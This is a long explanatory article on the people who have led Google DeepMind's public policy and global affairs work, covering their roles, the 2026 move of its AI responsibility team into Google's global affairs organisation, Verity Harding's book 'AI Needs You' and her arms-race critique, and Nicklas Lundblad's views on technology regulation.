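# The leaders of Google DeepMind's public policy and global affairs work

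## How DeepMind's policy work is organised and who has led it

Google DeepMind is the main artificial intelligence laboratory of Alphabet, Google's parent company. DeepMind started in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In April 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, its other large AI research group, to form Google DeepMind. The staff do basic research and build Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot and the AI answers in its search engine. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder, ran the laboratory until August 2026.

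Since about 2016 the laboratory has had its own staff for dealing with governments and the public. Public policy work in any company means dealing with officials and lawmakers over rules, by lobbying, writing positions on proposed laws and giving advice. In an AI laboratory a good part of the work is also internal, as Google's job adverts show. Google's *Senior Standards and Governance Manager, DeepMind* describes a manager who sets the protocols under which governments test the company's models, including classified tests. The manager also turns new technical standards into steps that engineers must follow before a launch, and drafts the company's position on who may audit its systems and what auditors may see. Google's *Executive Policy Engagement Lead, DeepMind* (2026) advertises a London post closer to ordinary government affairs. The post calls for ten years' experience, some of it spent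 advising top executives or government leaders, and for up to a quarter of the holder's time on international travel.

So policy and safety work overlap in practice. Someone who negotiates how a government will test a model needs to know how the laboratory tests it, and the resulting agreement can change how engineers work. This overlap explains much about how Google has arranged the teams and why some staff objected when it rearranged them in 2026.

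### The posts and their holders

Six people have led this work or a large part of it. Most of their titles come from speaker biographies, which are rarely dated, so if the start date of a job is unknown, the table gives the date at which the title is on record.

| Holder | Title | Dates | Previous employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verity Harding | Head of policy, leading the first policy team | From about 2016 | Google |
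| Jennifer Bernal (later Beroshi) | Acting Head of Policy and Partnerships | After Harding; exact dates unknown | Google |
| Nicklas Lundblad | Head of Global Policy and Public Affairs | In post in 2023; start and end unknown | Stripe |
| Dorothy Chou | Led public engagement | Dates unknown | — |
| Tom Lue | VP of Frontier AI Global Affairs | In post by May 2026; start unknown | Already at DeepMind as general counsel; before that, Waymo |
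| Owen Larter | Senior Director and Head of Frontier Policy and Public Affairs | In post by March 2026; start unknown | Microsoft |

Harding also helped to found DeepMind Ethics & Society, a research unit on the social effects of AI. Her successor, Jennifer Bernal, held the job only in an acting capacity. The OECD's undated biography, *Jennifer Bernal*, lists her as "Lead on Global Policy" at the top and "Acting Head of Policy and Partnerships" in the text. She had previously managed Google's policy strategy on media and intellectual property in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. She stayed on after her time as acting head. A podcast interview by the consultancy Analysys Mason, *Google DeepMind's vision* (2024), gives her name as Jennifer Beroshi and her title as Head of Policy Strategy and Development.

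Lundblad's title also varies between sources. OECD's *Nicklas Lundblad*, a speaker page for a 2023 event, lists him as Head of Global Policy and Public Affairs at "DeepMind". Impact CEE's *Nicklas Lundblad*, for another event that year, lists him as "Director of Public Policy" at "Google DeepMind". These are probably two names for one job, since both pages describe someone in charge of the laboratory's public policy. The OECD page may be older, since it uses the company's name from before the April 2023 merger, but this is weak evidence because many people kept saying "DeepMind" afterwards.

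Larter's title is better documented. It first appears in a dated source on 6 March, in The AI Policy Podcast's *A Crash Course on AI Standards with Google DeepMind's Owen Larter* (2026). The fuller version, with "Senior Director", appears with Frazier and Larter's *Scaling Laws* (2026), a podcast episode of 2 June. Lawfare's contributor page, *Owen Larter*, omits the word "frontier" and lists him as head of policy and public affairs. Apart from the word "frontier", Larter's title is very close to the one Lundblad held in 2023, which suggests that Larter took over the same post, but no dated announcement confirms a handover.

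Lue's and Larter's titles both now include the word "frontier", which refers to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time. Their predecessors' titles did not include it. The change may mean that the laboratory's policy staff now have a narrower focus and Google's central department handles the rest, or it may only reflect a change of fashion in job titles.

Chou worked in public engagement, which means informing the general public and civil society about AI and hearing what they think. It overlaps with policy work but has a different audience.

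As the table shows, many of these people had already worked at Google. Harding and Bernal came from its policy staff, and Lue had been a senior counsel there. Lundblad spent 13 years at Google, more than five of them as the vice president responsible for policy in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, before going to the payments company Stripe. DeepMind had its own policy team, but for much of its history it chose leaders for that team who had gained their experience at its parent company.

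### Who answers to whom

Lue has the widest remit of the six. According to Stanford University's *Tom Lue*, he oversees the laboratory's legal, public policy, and frontier AI safety and governance teams. He is a lawyer who previously worked in the US government. He was acting and deputy general counsel at the Office of Management and Budget, where he advised the White House and executive agencies, and he worked on national security and emerging technology at the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. He later worked at Google and at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, before becoming DeepMind's general counsel and head of governance.

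Larter runs one part of that work. The Ditchley Foundation's *Owen Larter* describes him as leading policy and public affairs worldwide, including the laboratory's government partnerships and its work on regulation. Larter presumably reports to Lue, who oversees public policy, although neither biography states this.

There is a case for putting lawyers, lobbyists and safety staff under one executive. Governments mostly want to talk to an AI company about what its models can do and how dangerous they are, and policy staff who work closely with safety staff will give better answers. But the arrangement also creates a conflict of interest, because the executive who argues for the company's view of regulation oversees people whose findings could undermine it.

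Google's global affairs organisation is separate from Google DeepMind, despite the similar wording in Lue's title. It handles lobbying and public policy for the whole company, from advertising to cloud computing. In March 2026, Google DeepMind appointed Jasjeet Sekhon, a political scientist and statistician, as chief strategy officer, with a remit that includes policy. It is unclear how Sekhon and Lue divide responsibility for policy.

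### From the edge of Google to its centre

These arrangements depend on how far DeepMind runs its own affairs. TIME reported that when Google bought the company in 2014, it promised the founders that nobody would use their technology for military or surveillance purposes, and that for years the London laboratory was highly independent of headquarters in California. In 2021 DeepMind's leaders tried to win more autonomy and failed. They had hoped an independent ethics board would govern the uses of their work, but it met once before Google replaced it with company-wide AI Principles.

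The 2023 merger brought the laboratory closer to Google. Alphabet also stopped reporting DeepMind among its "Other Bets", the category for long-range ventures, and began counting it as a corporate cost (Fortune, 2023). Some of Google's research on responsible AI at first stayed outside the merged laboratory, in Google Research, a separate unit that James Manyika took over at the time.

A year later, in April 2024, Google moved the responsible-AI teams in Google Research into Google DeepMind. It said in *Building for our AI future* that they needed "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google had also recently moved other responsibility teams to its central Trust and Safety group, where it was putting more money into testing. Some responsibility staff therefore worked alongside the people who build models, while others worked in a central department.

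On 5 August 2026 Google published *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, a set of memos by its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and Hassabis. Hassabis gave up daily management to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president, reporting to Pichai. Pichai wrote that Hassabis had already been spending much of his time "engaging externally" and would now give his full attention to shaping the future of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Hassabis said he would work with Pichai on "strategic and global AGI matters" from London.

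The memos do not cover how this affects the policy staff. The laboratory's best-known spokesman can now spend more time on the outside world, but he no longer manages the organisation that employs them. Pichai listed Kavukcuoglu's responsibilities as Gemini development, frontier research, and the teams for the Gemini app and for developers. He did not mention legal work, policy or safety governance. They may have been too minor for a memo about models, but the omission leaves it unclear who Lue reports to.

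The change also came when trust between staff and management was strained. According to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule and several leading researchers had left for competitors. Several employees had also said publicly that they resigned over an April agreement allowing the Pentagon to use Google's technology.

### The dispute over the AI responsibility team

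Three weeks after the memos, Erin Woo of the *Wall Street Journal* obtained an internal email announcing that Google was also moving the AI responsibility team, about 90 people under Helen King, from the laboratory to the global affairs organisation. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) described the transfer as part of a wider reorganisation in early September. According to Woo's report, as summarised in Drecksler's *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), the team tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies the psychological effects of chatbots on their users.

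Staff told managers they feared losing their independence and their ability to see what the Gemini developers were doing. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, drawing on the same report, adds that some asked to transfer to research teams staying in the laboratory, and that Google refused. Google denied that the change would harm its safety work. It said that many of its teams work on safety, and that by bringing the responsibility teams together "we're strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

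The worry about independence is understandable, because a lobbying department wants to be able to tell lawmakers that the company's models are safe, and a team inside it may find it harder to report that one of them is not. But the testers were also under pressure inside Google DeepMind, which had to ship Gemini and was running late by the summer of 2026. Reporting outside the product-building unit could in principle give them more freedom to deliver bad news. Google did not make that argument in its published statement, and global affairs is an odd choice of home if the aim was distance from commercial pressure. Lue's post had also already put policy and frontier safety under one executive inside the laboratory. If King's team was part of his portfolio, which is not certain, the testers shared an executive with policy staff well before September.

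The objection about access looks stronger, because Google's own reasoning supports it. In 2024 the company moved researchers into the laboratory so that they would be near the models. In 2026 it moved a large team out so that responsibility staff would be near each other. Both kinds of closeness are useful, but Google has not explained why the second now matters more. Testers who talk to developers every day hear about new training methods and capabilities early enough to design tests for them, while testers in another department have to rely on someone remembering to tell them.

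Little has been reported about how much access the team has lost. Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns*, an unsigned digest and so a weak source, reports that the team keeps its use of DeepMind's computing resources and that other safety teams, covering model behaviour, privacy and security, stay in the laboratory. If that is right, Google moved only some of the safety staff out of DeepMind. Computing resources would let the 90 staff test a model they have been given, but would not show them what the developers are planning next. All of these accounts date from around the announcement, which is too early to show whether the testing got better or worse.

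None of them mentions Lue or Larter, and it is unclear where the two men now work. The latest dated evidence, from the spring of 2026, places both at Google DeepMind, and at the end of May the laboratory was still advertising for its own policy staff. A reorganisation that moved safety testers into global affairs could easily have moved the policy team too, since that department handles lobbying and policy, but Google is not known to have announced such a move.

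## Verity Harding, the first policy team and the book "AI Needs You"

DeepMind had no policy team when Verity Harding arrived from Google in 2016. She had studied history at Oxford and then advised Nick Clegg, Britain's deputy prime minister, until 2013. In government she worked on a bill to update the powers of the security services and noticed that politicians knew much less about technology than the people who built it. She described this gap in a podcast interview for the software company 1Password, which Marshall wrote up in *Who's responsible for AI*. At Google she led security policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa after Edward Snowden's disclosures about state surveillance, and spent much of her time explaining digital privacy to politicians.

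Demis Hassabis offered Harding the job from a car, on his way to South Korea for the match in which AlphaGo, the company's Go-playing program, made DeepMind famous. She had been hoping for a quieter life, but she ended up briefing politicians from Barack Obama to Emmanuel Macron on what AI could do and what might go wrong, as Khalili (2026) reports in *This Former DeepMind Exec Thinks the AI Arms Race Could End in Disaster*, an interview for WIRED. She wanted them to think of AI as a tool with problems such as bias and security, rather than as the Terminator. In 2018 and 2019 she belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, which, according to the University of Cambridge, developed the first intergovernmental principles on AI. The G20 later adopted them. She was one of many experts, so it is hard to tell how much of the text she influenced.

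### DeepMind Ethics & Society

DeepMind launched the Ethics & Society unit in October 2017, with Harding and the technologist Sean Legassick as joint heads. In *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, written for the company, Legassick and Harding (2017) said the unit aimed to help technologists put ethics into practice and to help society anticipate and direct AI's effects on it. They started from the premise that all uses of AI should remain under meaningful human control.

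The unit had about eight staff and planned to grow to 25 within a year. WIRED UK's *DeepMind's new AI ethics unit is the company's next big move* (2017) listed six research areas, including economic impacts, accountability and AI morality, with topics ranging from biased algorithms to autonomous weapons. Six outside fellows advised the unit without pay. The New York Post's *Google creates ethics team to stop our future robot overlords* (2017) named them as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the economists Diane Coyle and Jeffrey Sachs, the climate expert Christiana Figueres, the computer scientist Edward Felten, and James Manyika, then at the consultancy McKinsey. None of the fellows had signed a non-disclosure agreement.

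DeepMind also paid for research elsewhere. On its page *Safety and Ethics*, it said it had given unrestricted grants to several universities and supported citizens' juries on AI ethics with the Royal Society and the RSA, two British learned bodies. It promised to disclose whom it funded but reserved the right to keep some amounts secret. That secrecy is hard to reconcile with the unit's principles, which included openness about funding, according to TechCentral.ie's *Google's DeepMind launches ethics unit* (2017).

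Critics of the unit had in mind DeepMind's 2015 agreement to work with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, on an app to detect acute kidney injury. The trust handed over the records of 1.6 million people without telling the patients. In 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data regulator, found that the Royal Free had failed to comply with data protection law. The Verge's *DeepMind launches new research team to investigate AI ethics* (2017) reported this as a ruling that the deal was illegal, although the finding was against the trust, not DeepMind. DeepMind admitted that it had "underestimated the complexity of the NHS".

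An ethics unit that studied society at large might not have caught this. Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups, but one of them is still secret* found no sign that the unit would examine DeepMind's own work, and The Verge reported that the unit's researchers would work in parallel to the product staff. DeepMind also had nine independent experts who reviewed its health projects and a secretive internal board that considered AGI, which co-founder Mustafa Suleyman described as a matter of the next 10 to 30 years. Most of what DeepMind might build in the meantime fell under neither group. Suleyman said that in-house specialists would give feedback to researchers and product teams, which would have provided some of the missing oversight. But DeepMind's announcement did not say that the staff or the fellows could stop a project, and the fellows' freedom to speak was useful only on matters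 they knew about.

DeepMind is not known to have announced the unit's closure. Ethics research continues at the laboratory under the philosopher Iason Gabriel, whose team wrote a 267-page report on AI agents, according to The Next Web's *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*. When the bid for autonomy failed in 2021, Hassabis told employees that an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work, according to Invezz's *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind* (2021). Manyika, one of the six independent fellows, also became a Google executive, and took over Google Research in 2023.

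### The Partnership on AI

Harding also helped to found the Partnership on AI, where technology companies, charities and academics discuss AI's effects and try to agree on good practice. Its founding members were DeepMind, Amazon, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and IBM. It launched by the autumn of 2016, although Harding's Cambridge biography dates it to 2017. WIRED UK reported in October 2017 that it had launched a little over a year before.

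The biography's date may come from the Partnership's first year of visible growth. In *2017* (2017), a review of its year, DeepMind said it had co-chaired the Partnership, which had added 43 members and hired an executive director, Terah Lyons. Membership growth is a weak measure of success for a body meant to change how companies behave, and Quartz complained that the Partnership had done little since May 2017 except retweet its board members. That criticism came early, while the Partnership was still hiring. Suleyman expected it to commission research, and said one challenge was getting all the companies to agree on a direction. The Partnership continued after Harding left DeepMind and remains independent of the company.

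### The argument of "AI Needs You"

The book grew out of a workshop that Harding ran in 2019 with Diane Coyle, one of the unit's fellows. *Lessons from history* (Harding, 2020) announced a year of research at Cambridge on what AI policy could learn from earlier inventions. Princeton University Press published the resulting book in March 2024. Harding had finished or nearly finished writing it when ChatGPT appeared, and she changed little.

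Her argument begins with the claim that technology is never neutral, which she and Legassick had already made on DeepMind's behalf in 2017. In *The Most Transformative Tech of Our Time Needs Your Help*, a summary of the book, Harding explains that politics and culture decide which research gets money and how a society receives and regulates the results. AI will therefore reflect the people who make it, including their flaws. But if politics shapes technology, citizens can shape it too, even if they are not computer scientists. For example, whether to allow an AI doctor depends partly on what people want from medicine. Harding then turns to history for evidence that democracies have shaped technology before.

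Harding arrives at four principles, which BCG Henderson Institute's *AI Needs You with Verity Harding* lists as peaceful intent, embracing limitations, purpose over profit, and societal trust. They correspond to the four historical chapters in the table of contents of *AI Needs You*: one on space, one on IVF and two on the internet.

In 1967, during the Cold War, the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed the Outer Space Treaty. They declared the exploration of space "the province of all mankind", gave up any right to claim territory there and agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. Harding takes this as proof that rivals can cooperate in dangerous times if their leaders want to. She also admires how little the treaty covers. Its drafters did not try to foresee everything, so a basic legal framework was in place before anyone landed on the moon. For AI, she wants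 governments to agree early on peaceful purposes and accept that the agreement will be incomplete.

**IVF.** The birth of Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, in 1978 raised the question of what scientists may do with a human embryo outside the body, which British law did not settle. In 1982 the government appointed a committee to consider it, chaired by the moral philosopher Mary Warnock. (Harding's 2020 essay calls it a Royal Commission, but it was a less formal committee of inquiry.) Two years later the committee proposed a public authority to license clinics and laboratories, and a rule that researchers could study an embryo for no more than 14 days after fertilisation. Around that time a structure called the primitive streak appears, after which an embryo can no longer split into twins. The committee could have defended other limits, but it wanted one that anybody could check by counting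 days.

Several members dissented from parts of the report. In 1985 a bill that would have banned embryo research won a large majority at an early stage in the House of Commons and failed only because it ran out of time. In 1990 Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, which created a licensing authority and put the 14-day limit into law.

Harding credits the government with starting this process, and Warnock with building a consensus among scientists and the public. Harding also argues that the rules helped research, because scientists who knew the limit could work freely within it. She therefore advises governments to embrace limitations by deciding what AI must not do, and proposes starting with AI-enabled surveillance.

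The Warnock committee seems to have made the politics of embryo research manageable by giving MPs a specific number and a specific regulator to vote on. In the BCG Henderson Institute's account, Britain succeeded by "depoliticizing the technology", but this fits neither the book's first premise, that all technology is political, nor the six years of parliamentary argument after the committee's report. If the committee succeeded by making the politics manageable, a Warnock committee for AI would need to find something as easy to check as the age of an embryo. That is difficult because the same model can tutor a child and help to run a surveillance system.

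**The internet.** The Clinton administration wanted a framework for the early internet that suited both business and the public. In 1998 this led to ICANN, a non-profit corporation that manages domain names, so that no single company or foreign government controlled them. Harding sees this as a government guiding a technology without running it. Her second internet chapter covers the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when commercial data collection and state surveillance damaged public trust. She saw some of this damage from inside Google. The lessons she draws for AI are to put purpose ahead of profit and to earn trust before a scandal makes it necessary.

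### How well the cases fit AI

IVF developed slowly. The Act came twelve years after the first birth, and a law on the same schedule after the release of ChatGPT would arrive in 2034. The committee also had to consider only a small number of clinics and laboratories, all of which a British regulator could inspect. A country that licenses AI developers does not have the same control over models from abroad.

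Private ownership weakens the space treaty in particular as a precedent for AI. In 1967, only governments could reach orbit. Harding acknowledges in her 2020 essay that the treaty's drafters did not anticipate companies such as SpaceX, and that the treaty will probably not last as a framework for this reason. Private companies already build most advanced AI, so AI today is closer to the situation in which she expects the treaty to fail. ICANN is a better precedent in this respect because companies were involved from the beginning.

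Only the space race had military stakes comparable to AI's. The treaty banned weapons of mass destruction from orbit but not spy satellites or long-range missiles, so the superpowers gave up little that their armed forces valued. A similar treaty might rule out a few especially dangerous uses of AI, but it would not show that governments will give up uses they want.

Harding may have chosen cases that were successes. Her 2020 plan included a fourth case, Europe's ban on genetically modified crops, which the book leaves out. Her reason is unknown, and she may simply have wanted a shorter book. But the case would have been a useful test, because public opposition largely kept the technology out, and readers who agree that citizens should shape technology would disagree about whether that was a good result. The book does cover some failures, as its second internet chapter is about things going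 wrong. Princeton University Press says that she rejects the common comparison of AI with the atomic bomb. Yet nuclear history also includes the kind of cooperation she is looking for, since the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty and signed it in 1968.

### Reviews

The reviews that Princeton University Press quotes are positive, as expected from the book's publisher. John Thornhill of the Financial Times called Harding "bilingual in politics and tech", and Sue Halpern, in the New York Review of Books, described the book as an "eminently readable" account of past debates. Harding's own page for *AI Needs You* quotes the Guardian's review, which calls it "timely and fascinating". Fernandez Rysavy (2025), in *Review of AI Needs You*, recommends it to teachers of business ethics for its examples of building consensus among many groups.

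An unsigned review republished by Nordot is much harsher about the book's remedies. The reviewer would have given the book nine out of ten as a history of how AI got here, but complains that the history takes up most of it. The reviewer also complains that the advice to readers amounts to writing to their representatives, speaking to school officials and joining a union, and thinks Harding is too gentle with technology companies. The review says she leaves out their taxes, AI's demand for electricity and any serious plan for government oversight. The complaint about gentleness is somewhat unfair, since the review quotes her as writing of Silicon Valley that "Greed is winning." In Irish Tech News' *AI Needs You How We Can Change AI's Future*, the reviewer praised the analysis but came away "a little depressed", doubting that politics in its present state could do what the book asks.

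The complaint about remedies seems right, because Harding shows that governments have managed new technologies before but says less about what they should do about AI now. She is not known to have answered these reviewers directly. In the 1Password interview, she said policymaking is slow, hard and often boring, but that she believes in it anyway. She also called talk of human extinction from AI "very unhelpful", because it hides more pressing problems and AI's benefits. She said she did not think AI would cause extinction, but gave no argument for that. Bostrom, one of the fellows she had worked with, is best known for arguing that the danger is real.

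### The arms race

Harding now directs the AI & Geopolitics Project at Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy and runs Formation Advisory, a consultancy that advises chief executives on AI. The Cambridge project challenges the idea that the United States and China are in an AI arms race that only one can win, through research, meetings of policymakers and publications for a wider audience. It held a meeting on the subject at Jesus College in January 2026, and in June it published an anthology, *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, with contributors including the war historian Lawrence Freedman and the former Japanese foreign minister Taro Kono.

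Harding argues that talking about an arms race helps to cause one. Leaders who believe they are in a life-or-death race will avoid slowing down or helping anyone else. Other countries see this and do the same, and work on shared problems stops. In her essay for the anthology, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, she calls the idea "a self-fulfilling prophecy". She adds that AI has no finish line, so nobody can win and nobody knows when to stop. However, The Bookseller's *Verity Harding in conversation about the future of AI* quotes her as granting "some truth" to the arms-race story, and according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), a news brief on the anthology, she considers competition between nations inevitable.

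When Khalili asked her where the idea came from, she named both people who sincerely thought that democracies should control a dangerous technology and opponents of regulation who found China a convenient threat. She also said that the major AI laboratories are complicit, because a technology so powerful that only they can handle it gives them power. This is a much sharper criticism of the industry than her reviewers found in the book. She made it years after leaving DeepMind, and remembers her time there as one of international cooperation.

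Some evidence supports her view of who promoted the idea. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a US commission, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and full of industry insiders, which in 2021 warned about China and called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI. The dates fit less well with her account of when the idea took hold. Harding told Khalili that the arms-race idea became accepted wisdom very quickly around the time of ChatGPT, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine. But the commission reported more than a year before ChatGPT, the US imposed export controls on advanced chips a month before it, and Harding was already complaining about the "arms-race" narrative in August 2020.

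The historian Niall Ferguson thinks the race is real. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), he describes two "barely controlled AI races", one between companies and one between superpowers, constrained only by money and physical limits. Harding also accepts that countries compete, so the two disagree mainly about how much calling it a race adds to the competition, which is difficult to measure. The Trump administration titled its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the AI Race", as Burrows points out in *Beyond the Space Race*, but it might have adopted the same policies under a different title. Chips have military uses whatever the competition is called. Harding has shown that the phrase is widespread in policy and has a plausible account of how it does harm, but she has not shown that governments would behave very differently without it.

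Harding urges policymakers to compare AI with the space race instead, because that rivalry produced a treaty. The scholarly article *Against the new space race* objects that this comparison makes AI look like a contest with one winner and puts pressure on governments to regulate less. Politicians may well hear only the word "race" and overlook the treaty. By Harding's own theory of how metaphors work, that is a reason to choose a different one.

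Her most concrete proposal, which she described to Khalili, is for middle-sized powers to form a coalition. She suggested Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, India and the UK. Canada has critical minerals, Britain has talent and start-ups, and India has a huge number of users, so together they could bargain with the superpowers instead of siding with one of them. She also supports building AI capacity in Britain and Europe, but thinks it unrealistic for every country to make everything itself. But all six except India are military allies of the United States, and would find it hard to stay neutral if Washington asked them to choose.

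## Nicklas Lundblad on regulation and Dorothy Chou on public engagement

Harding wants governments to decide early what a technology must not do. Nicklas Lundblad, who led DeepMind's policy work after her, has been more interested in whether anyone can enforce such a decision and the downsides of trying. Biteback Publishing's *Nicklas Berild Lundblad* lists a doctorate in informatics, a master's degree in technology law and a first degree in philosophy. While at DeepMind, he belonged to two OECD expert groups, one on AI risk and accountability and one on AI futures.

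In December 2024 the company released an almost hour-long conversation between Lundblad and the mathematician Hannah Fry, who hosts its podcast. According to the summary in Google DeepMind's *The Balancing Act*, he wanted adaptable, evidence-based regulation and preferred reducing harm to outright bans. He also stressed how complicated it is to weigh the risks of a new technology against its rewards. Few people in the industry would disagree with this, so his reasons matter more than his position. He gave some of those reasons in a book he wrote 24 years earlier, before he worked for Google, Stripe or DeepMind.

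### The cost of enforcing a rule

In *Technotopias*, a collection of essays for the Swedish free-market think tank Timbro, Lundblad (2000) thought that the internet could usually be regulated, but that the controls required might be unacceptable. A government could stop criminals from using the post if it opened every letter, but most citizens would refuse to live like that. He suggested aiming for "functional equivalence", a term he took from debates about electronic signatures. Under this standard, the internet should be about as free of illegal acts as the telephone or the post, since no channel is completely free of them. To compare them, he imagined dividing the number of illegal acts on each channel by the amount of information it carries. He doubted that anyone could calculate this ratio, but he did not think it obvious that the internet's would be higher.

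Lundblad identified four points at which the state can intervene: when a technology enters society, when people possess it, when engineers design it and when people use it. He considered use the hardest to control because it involves the most people. He called the expense of policing a rule its "sanction cost", and thought that for new technology this cost often exceeded the rule's value.

Slow lawmaking adds to the problem. In 1998 Sweden passed an act on electronic bulletin boards, just as their users were moving to the web. The act defined bulletin boards so broadly that it also covered many websites, whose owners then had to keep an overview of what visitors posted. Lundblad had not heard of anyone applying the act. He thought a law that applied too broadly was more dangerous than an outdated one, because businesses could not tell what the broad law required of them.

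One of his predictions was wrong. He wrote that he would need software that could search the whole web to stop people from copying his essay, and he expected the web's growth to make its content nearly impossible to control by June 2001. But search engines kept up with that growth, and since 2007 YouTube has automatically compared uploads with a library of copyrighted works. New technology can make enforcement cheaper as well as more expensive. With AI, for example, a regulator may be able to use one model to check the output of another.

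### Why nobody can prove a general technology safe

Lundblad also argued in 2000 that new technology makes legal rules harder to apply. A lawyer describes what somebody did and then decides whether a rule covers it, which works as long as the list of things people can do stays fairly stable. New technology keeps adding to that list. His example was the mobile phone, which people had begun to use to trade shares and pay for goods. Each addition creates cases that the old rule fits poorly, and eventually people ignore the rule outside the obvious cases.

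The same reasoning shows why it is so hard to prove that a general-purpose AI model is safe. Testers can show that a model fails in a particular situation, or that it passes every test they have run, but they cannot test uses that nobody has thought of yet. If a law required proof of safety before release, regulators would have to block every model or accept something weaker than proof. This is a good argument for basing regulation on evidence of harm, but it doesn't settle how much evidence regulators should require before acting.

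It also favours a socio-technical approach, which means judging an AI system together with the people and institutions that use it. Lundblad was already close to this view in *Technotopias*. He attributed the internet's social effects to how people used it and to a longer trend towards individualism, and thought its designers had foreseen few of them. In his view, technology "gives us space in which to act" rather than steering us. If he is right, laboratory tests of a model miss much of what determines whether it will do harm.

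### Four tools applied to a hiring system

Lundblad used "regulation" to mean any steering that has actual effects, so a contract or a piece of engineering might count, but a law that nobody follows hardly did. He drew on the American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, whose 1999 book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* describes law, social norms, markets and architecture (technical design) as four constraints on what people do.

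A biased hiring system shows how the four work together. Suppose a company uses the CVs of its past hires to train software that ranks job applicants. Most of those hires were men, so the software learns to rank CVs like theirs higher. Deleting names does not solve this, because hobbies and career breaks also give clues to an applicant's sex.

Discrimination law lets rejected applicants sue whether a person or a program made the choice. But an applicant who receives a form letter doesn't know how the software ranked her, so the law has little effect unless somebody records the rankings. Engineers can design the software to log each decision, compare how often men and women reach the shortlist, and adjust the model before an employer uses it. They will do this more readily if it helps sell the product. Large employers can refuse to buy software without an independent audit, and insurers can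 charge more to cover unaudited software. Market pressure alone is weak, since the vendor's customer is the employer and the person harmed is the applicant. Norms matter most when recruiters use the software, because a recruiter may notice a pattern in the rejections if she reads some of the rejected CVs instead of treating the score as final.

A socio-technical regulator would therefore want to know how recruiters use the ranking as well as how accurate it is. Lundblad's functional equivalence suggests comparing the software with the people who would otherwise sort the CVs, who have their own prejudices. If the software discriminates less than they do, a ban would make hiring less fair. But the comparison has to cover more than average discrimination, because a popular program can reject the same applicant at hundreds of companies for the same bad reason, while a prejudiced recruiter affects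 one company.

### European categories and American sums

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as social scoring, as an "unacceptable risk". Hiring software is high-risk, so its makers have to manage risks, check their data and allow for human oversight. Chatbot makers mainly have to ensure users know they are talking to a machine, and most other uses carry few new duties. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful.

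The United States has no comparable federal law. Since 1981, presidents have required most federal agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of a major rule before adopting it. An agency that wanted to require employers to audit hiring software would estimate the cost of the audits and compare it with the discrimination they would prevent.

European companies know their duties in advance, but those duties apply even if their product has hurt no one, and lawmakers may put a use in the wrong class. The American method can spare harmless products, but it depends on estimates that are poor for harms such as humiliation and worse for a disaster that has never happened.

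Lundblad's arguments can be used both for and against the AI Act. His point about the sanction cost is a cost-benefit argument, and his example of Swedish bulletin boards is a warning against fixing legal categories while a technology is changing. His dislike of bans is also hard to reconcile with the European idea of unacceptable risk, which he and Fry discussed. But the Act mostly classifies uses of AI, such as hiring, instead of the underlying technology, and someone with a socio-technical view should approve of that.

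### Waiting until it is too late

Lundblad's approach suits biased hiring because the harm comes in many small cases. Regulators can count them, courts can compensate the victims and engineers can correct the software. The approach may not suit severe risks, because if a model helps somebody build a biological weapon, the first clear evidence of harm could be an epidemic. Governments don't wait for evidence of harm before controlling plutonium. Fry raised the general problem when she asked whether AI needs its own regulation and mentioned plutonium and the gene-editing tool CRISPR, according to a list of her questions in the blog post *The Balancing Act*.

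Lundblad had answered an older version of this objection in 2000. The American critic Neil Postman had retold a myth in which the god Theuth presents his inventions to an Egyptian king, who decides which to admit. Lundblad took Postman to mean that a society can choose whether to admit a technology but cannot control it afterwards. He replied that almost no inventions go through such a decision. People had developed and spread most information technology without asking anyone, so a theory that allows control only when a technology is introduced implies that there is never any control. The theory would also make most existing technology law pointless, because that law deals with how technology is used.

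This is a good reply to Postman, but it works less well against people who want early rules for AI. Lundblad made an exception for encryption. He wrote that governments had a real chance to control its introduction because it was hard to copy, took a lot of knowledge to produce and was at first available only to a small group. They lost that chance when Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy, an easy-to-use encryption program. The most advanced AI models today resemble encryption before that release, because only a few companies can afford to train them.

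Lundblad also argued in *Technotopias* that the state needs a "point of responsibility", somebody it can hold to account when a rule is broken. He told the story of French officials who asked Netscape to put a back door into its web browser's encryption. Netscape's representative explained that this would be useless, because a loose group of volunteers developed the protocol and would quickly produce a version without the back door. The officials reportedly dropped the request. A company that keeps its AI model on its own servers is a point of responsibility, but once it publishes the weights, the numbers needed to run the model, it can no longer withdraw the model. Lundblad's reasoning therefore supports checks before release, at least for the most powerful models.

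He also thought that as a society comes to depend on a technology, it loses some of its power to control that technology. Regulators who wait learn more about its harms but can do less about them, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. In 2000 this loss of control did not worry Lundblad, because he believed communication technology was moving power from the state to individuals. He called the result a "pleasant powerlessness". It is much less clear that AI moves power in the same direction, because so few companies can build the best models.

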